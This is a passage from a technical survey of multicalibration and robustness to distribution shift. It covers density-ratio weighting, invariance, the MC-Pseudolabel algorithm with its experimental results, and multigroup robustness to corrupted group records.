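E[h(X, Y)(Y − p(X)) | p(X) = v] ≈ 0

for every group function h and every predicted value v. The density ratio then compares how common each combination of covariates and outcome is in the two populations. People who are urban, old and admitted make up 15 percent of the source and 21 percent of the changed district, so their weight is 1.4. Those who are urban, old and not admitted make up 10 and 49 percent, so their weight is 4.9. Everyone else has a weight of 0.4. With these weights, an audit of the source rates finds an error of 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.21 among people with the prediction 0.6, which is the planner's whole error.

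To calculate these weights, analysts need outcomes from the district or a good guess about how those outcomes differ. They therefore usually work with several source populations, called environments or domains, and hope that new places differ in similar ways.

A medical example from Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, shows how this can work. Infections visible on a chest X-ray relate to lung cancer in the same way at every hospital, but the marks that technicians put on X-rays do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients at each hospital are ill. A visible sign agrees with the diagnosis in 75 percent of patients everywhere. A technician's mark agrees with it in 90 percent of patients at hospital A, 70 percent at hospital B and only 20 percent at hospital C, which is not in the training data. Among patients with the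 same diagnosis, the sign and the mark are unrelated. These are the average squared errors:

| Predictor | A and B together | C |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor for A and B, using sign and mark | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Best predictor using only the sign | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The predictor in the top row is right on average for every combination of sign and mark in the pooled data, so it passes every audit based on these two covariates. But it gives patients with a mark and no sign a 57 percent chance of being ill, while 75 percent of them are ill at hospital A and 44 percent at hospital B. Weighting the pooled records to resemble either hospital exposes this error. The predictor that uses only the sign passes at both hospitals.

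### Why relabelling cannot help, and what invariance means

Suppose the family of group functions contains the density ratio of every target the analyst wants to cover. Wu and colleagues prove that relabelling a multicalibrated predictor's outputs, such as turning every 0.6 into 0.5, then cannot reduce its squared error in any of these targets by more than 2√α. Here α limits the square of the violation, averaged over predicted values, so α = 0.0001 limits the possible gain to 0.02.

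This is because weighting the source by a target's density ratio reproduces that target, including its outcomes. A predictor that passes the audit with these weights is therefore calibrated in the target, so people there who receive the prediction v have an average outcome of about v. That average is the best single prediction for them under squared error.

The same reasoning connects multicalibration to invariance, the aim of a 2019 method called invariant risk minimization. A predictor is invariant if, in every environment, the outcome rate among people who receive a given prediction equals that prediction. If the group functions are the density ratios between each environment and the pooled data, multicalibration means calibration in each environment separately, which is the same as invariance. Wald and colleagues proved the exact version of this equivalence, and Wu and colleagues later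 extended it to approximate conditions. The approximate version is weaker if one environment supplies only a small share of the data, because errors in that environment hardly show in the pooled data.

The guarantee also covers some populations outside the training data. If a predictor is calibrated at A and B, it is calibrated in any population whose distribution is a linear combination of theirs, even with negative coefficients. Hospital C's distribution is 3.5 times B's minus 2.5 times A's, since 3.5 × 0.7 − 2.5 × 0.9 = 0.2. Small errors at A and B grow at C because the coefficients multiply them. If the sign became less reliable at C, no combination of A and B would match C, so the guarantee would not apply.

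The environments therefore have to differ in ways that reveal misleading features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a feature can otherwise look invariant. For example, if the mark agreed with the diagnosis in 90 percent of patients at both A and B, an analyst would have no reason to distrust it.

Even when the guarantee holds, the predictor can be far from the best available in a target population. At hospital C, the predictor that uses only the sign has an error of 0.19, and relabelling cannot improve it. A predictor fitted to C's own patients would have an error of 0.13, because it would account for the mark usually meaning the opposite there. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is also invariant in this example, so an analyst has to require accuracy as well as invariance.

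### When no useful predictor can pass

The true probabilities p\* satisfy every condition when groups are based on covariates, but there may be no solution when groups depend on the outcome. Wu and colleagues give the example h(x, y) = y. Weighting people by their outcome produces a population in which everybody was admitted. For a prediction of 0.6 that is calibrated in the source, the violation is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Only a predictor that predicts every outcome exactly could be calibrated in both populations.

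The shift in the changed district is much milder, but there is still no predictor based on location and age that is calibrated in both the source and the district. The urban old have a rate of 0.6 in the source and 0.3 in the district. Whichever other cells share their prediction, the combined rate differs between the two populations.

The analyst therefore needs a family large enough to cover the likely shifts but small enough to leave a useful predictor. Wu and colleagues prove that the largest family a calibrated predictor can satisfy consists of the density ratios of all populations in which relabelling cannot improve it, together with their linear combinations. In practice the ratios have to be estimated, and they propose two ways:

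- If the records name their environment, train a classifier to estimate from covariates and outcome which environment a record came from. Its probabilities are proportional to the density ratios.
- If they do not, fit a simple model and weight each record by that model's squared error, on the assumption that people from a hidden minority tend to have large errors.

### The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm

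Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, corrects an already trained model. A pseudolabel is an artificial outcome that replaces the recorded one during training. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Round the model's predictions to a grid, so that many people share each value.
2. Among the people who share a value, fit a linear regression of the outcome on the group functions. The fitted values are the pseudolabels.
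3. Compare the squared error of the rounded predictions with that of the pseudolabels. If the gap between them has stopped shrinking, return the rounded predictor from before the latest update.
4. Otherwise, train the model to predict the pseudolabels from the covariates alone, and go back to step 1.

Step 4 is necessary because the group functions use the outcome, which nobody knows when making a prediction. If the groups depend only on covariates, the pseudolabels are themselves valid predictions, and the procedure becomes the level-set boosting of Globus-Harris and colleagues.

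As in level-set boosting, a small gap means that no group function has a large violation, but the algorithm may never reach a small gap. Level-set boosting converges because each round reduces the squared error, whereas retraining on pseudolabels can increase it. For groups that depend on the outcome, Wu and colleagues prove convergence only when covariates and outcome together follow a multivariate normal distribution, the group functions are linear, and the algorithm starts from the best source predictor and skips the rounding. Under these conditions, the predictions approach the best invariant predictor at a geometric rate.

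The algorithm can get stuck in the X-ray example. Among patients with both the sign and the mark, the mark agrees with the diagnosis for every ill patient and no healthy one. An environment classifier that uses the diagnosis therefore gives ill patients one probability of hospital A and healthy patients another, and the regression in step 2 reproduces the diagnoses exactly. Training on these pseudolabels returns the original predictor, which still uses the mark, although a better invariant predictor exists. Wu and colleagues designed the algorithm for numerical outcomes and leave classification to future work.

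### Income, poverty and ships

They tested it on three datasets. One task was to predict personal income in occupations absent from the training data, and another was to estimate poverty from satellite images of new countries. In the third, the model predicted a merchant ship's power consumption at different times and wind speeds from those in training, without environment labels. They compared the method with ordinary training and with nine other robust methods on the datasets with environments, or five on the ship data. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and chose the best using source data:

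| Method | Income: error | Poverty: correlation | Ship power: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 1.92 ± 0.23 |
| Best other robust method | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 1.61 ± 0.20 |
| Ordinary training on target data | 0.332 ± 0.001 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 1.18 ± 0.01 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. The correlation is between predicted and actual poverty, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower.

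MC-Pseudolabel clearly beat the best alternative only on income. On poverty and ship power, its lead was smaller than the standard errors. On income and ship power, it closed about 40 percent of the gap between ordinary training and training on target data, but on poverty it closed less than 10 percent. When the researchers chose settings using target data, the CVaR method did slightly better on ship power, with 1.49 against MC-Pseudolabel's 1.52.

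MC-Pseudolabel may be easier to tune than its rivals, though. On the ship data, settings that gave it low error in the source also tended to give it low error in the target, which was not true of ordinary training. This would help an analyst who has no target outcomes to use in choosing settings.

### Calibration in each training domain

Wald and colleagues aim for invariance more directly, by making a model calibrated in every training domain. They prove that this removes misleading features in linear models with normally distributed covariates, if there are enough domains and they vary enough. One version of the theorem requires more than twice as many domains as misleading features, so 50 such features would require at least 101 hospitals. They also assume no hidden variables and no direct effect of the domain on the outcome.

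They tested three tools: choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error across domains, adjusting predictions with a curve that minimizes the worst domain's error, and adding CLOvE, a penalty for miscalibration, during training. CLOvE raised accuracy from 66.7 to 75.8 percent for tumour detection in tissue from an unseen hospital. It also raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6 to 44.2 percent for classifying land use from satellite images.

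It is less clear that calibration in each domain was always the reason. On the tumour data, a curve fitted to all domains together and one that protected the worst domain both reached 71.2 percent. On the satellite data, the curve that protected the worst domain reached 37.2 percent and the pooled one only 33.1. In Wu and colleagues' poverty experiment, CLOvE did slightly worse than ordinary training (0.46 against 0.48) unless they tuned it on target data.

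### Is invariance the right aim?

Reddy and colleagues argue that it is not enough when confounders are hidden. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a covariate within every environment but falls with it in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and invariant risk minimization and two other robust methods behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment's covariates, such as their mean and spread, recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

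They also cite a study of 16 tabular datasets in which models that used every available covariate did better in new populations than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome. This suggests collecting more covariates before discarding unstable ones. In the district where the urban old live with relatives, the planner may not know who lives alone but may find the local share who do, s, in a census. With the risks above, the rate for the urban old is 0.3 + 0.6s. An analyst whose source data come from districts with different shares could learn this relation, and the predictor could then adjust for the difference between districts instead of ignoring it. It would correctly predict 0.3 for a district where s is zero.

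Collecting outcomes in the target also helps, but the model's features limit how much. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) considers a model that keeps a fixed summary of the covariates and relearns the average outcome for each value of that summary. Let μ be the share of people with a given summary value who belong to a group. The group's largest size-weighted multicalibration error, over all possible outcomes, is the average of μ(1 − μ). If the summary contains only location and half the people at each location are old, the error for old people can reach 0.25. The error is certain to be zero only if the summary determines who belongs to the group.

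### False records in one group

Sometimes the changed outcomes are in the source itself, for instance because one group's records are wrong. Suppose the source wrongly gives the urban old a rate of 0.3. A linear regression with one term for location and one for age, which used to predict 0.4 for everyone, now predicts 0.475 for the rural young and 0.325 for the rural old. The rural records are unchanged, but the false urban records affect the rural predictions through the shared term for age.

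Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, ask for learning algorithms that prevent this. The average prediction in each group of a family may change only by about as much as that group's own records do. They show that multiaccuracy on the training records is enough if the possible predictors are not too complex, because the predictor has to match the group's recorded average before and after the corruption, and that average stays the same if nobody alters the group's records. They also prove that any algorithm that is robust in this sense and gets the overall average right must be approximately multiaccurate.

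In experiments with census data, logistic regression and a small neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The recorded incomes of some white men were changed from below to above that threshold, and training on this data made both models biased for white women and for black men and women. Correcting the models for multiaccuracy on the same corrupted data kept the bias in these groups low, with similar accuracy. The guarantee is weighted by group size, so it is weak for small groups.

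It also does not help the group with the false records. In the four-cell example, a corrected predictor with all four cells in its family would keep the rural predictions at 0.6 and 0.2 but still predict 0.3 for the urban old. Stavropoulos notes that the results of Hu and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues have different aims or need further assumptions, and do not directly bound a classifier's error in a target population with unknown outcomes.
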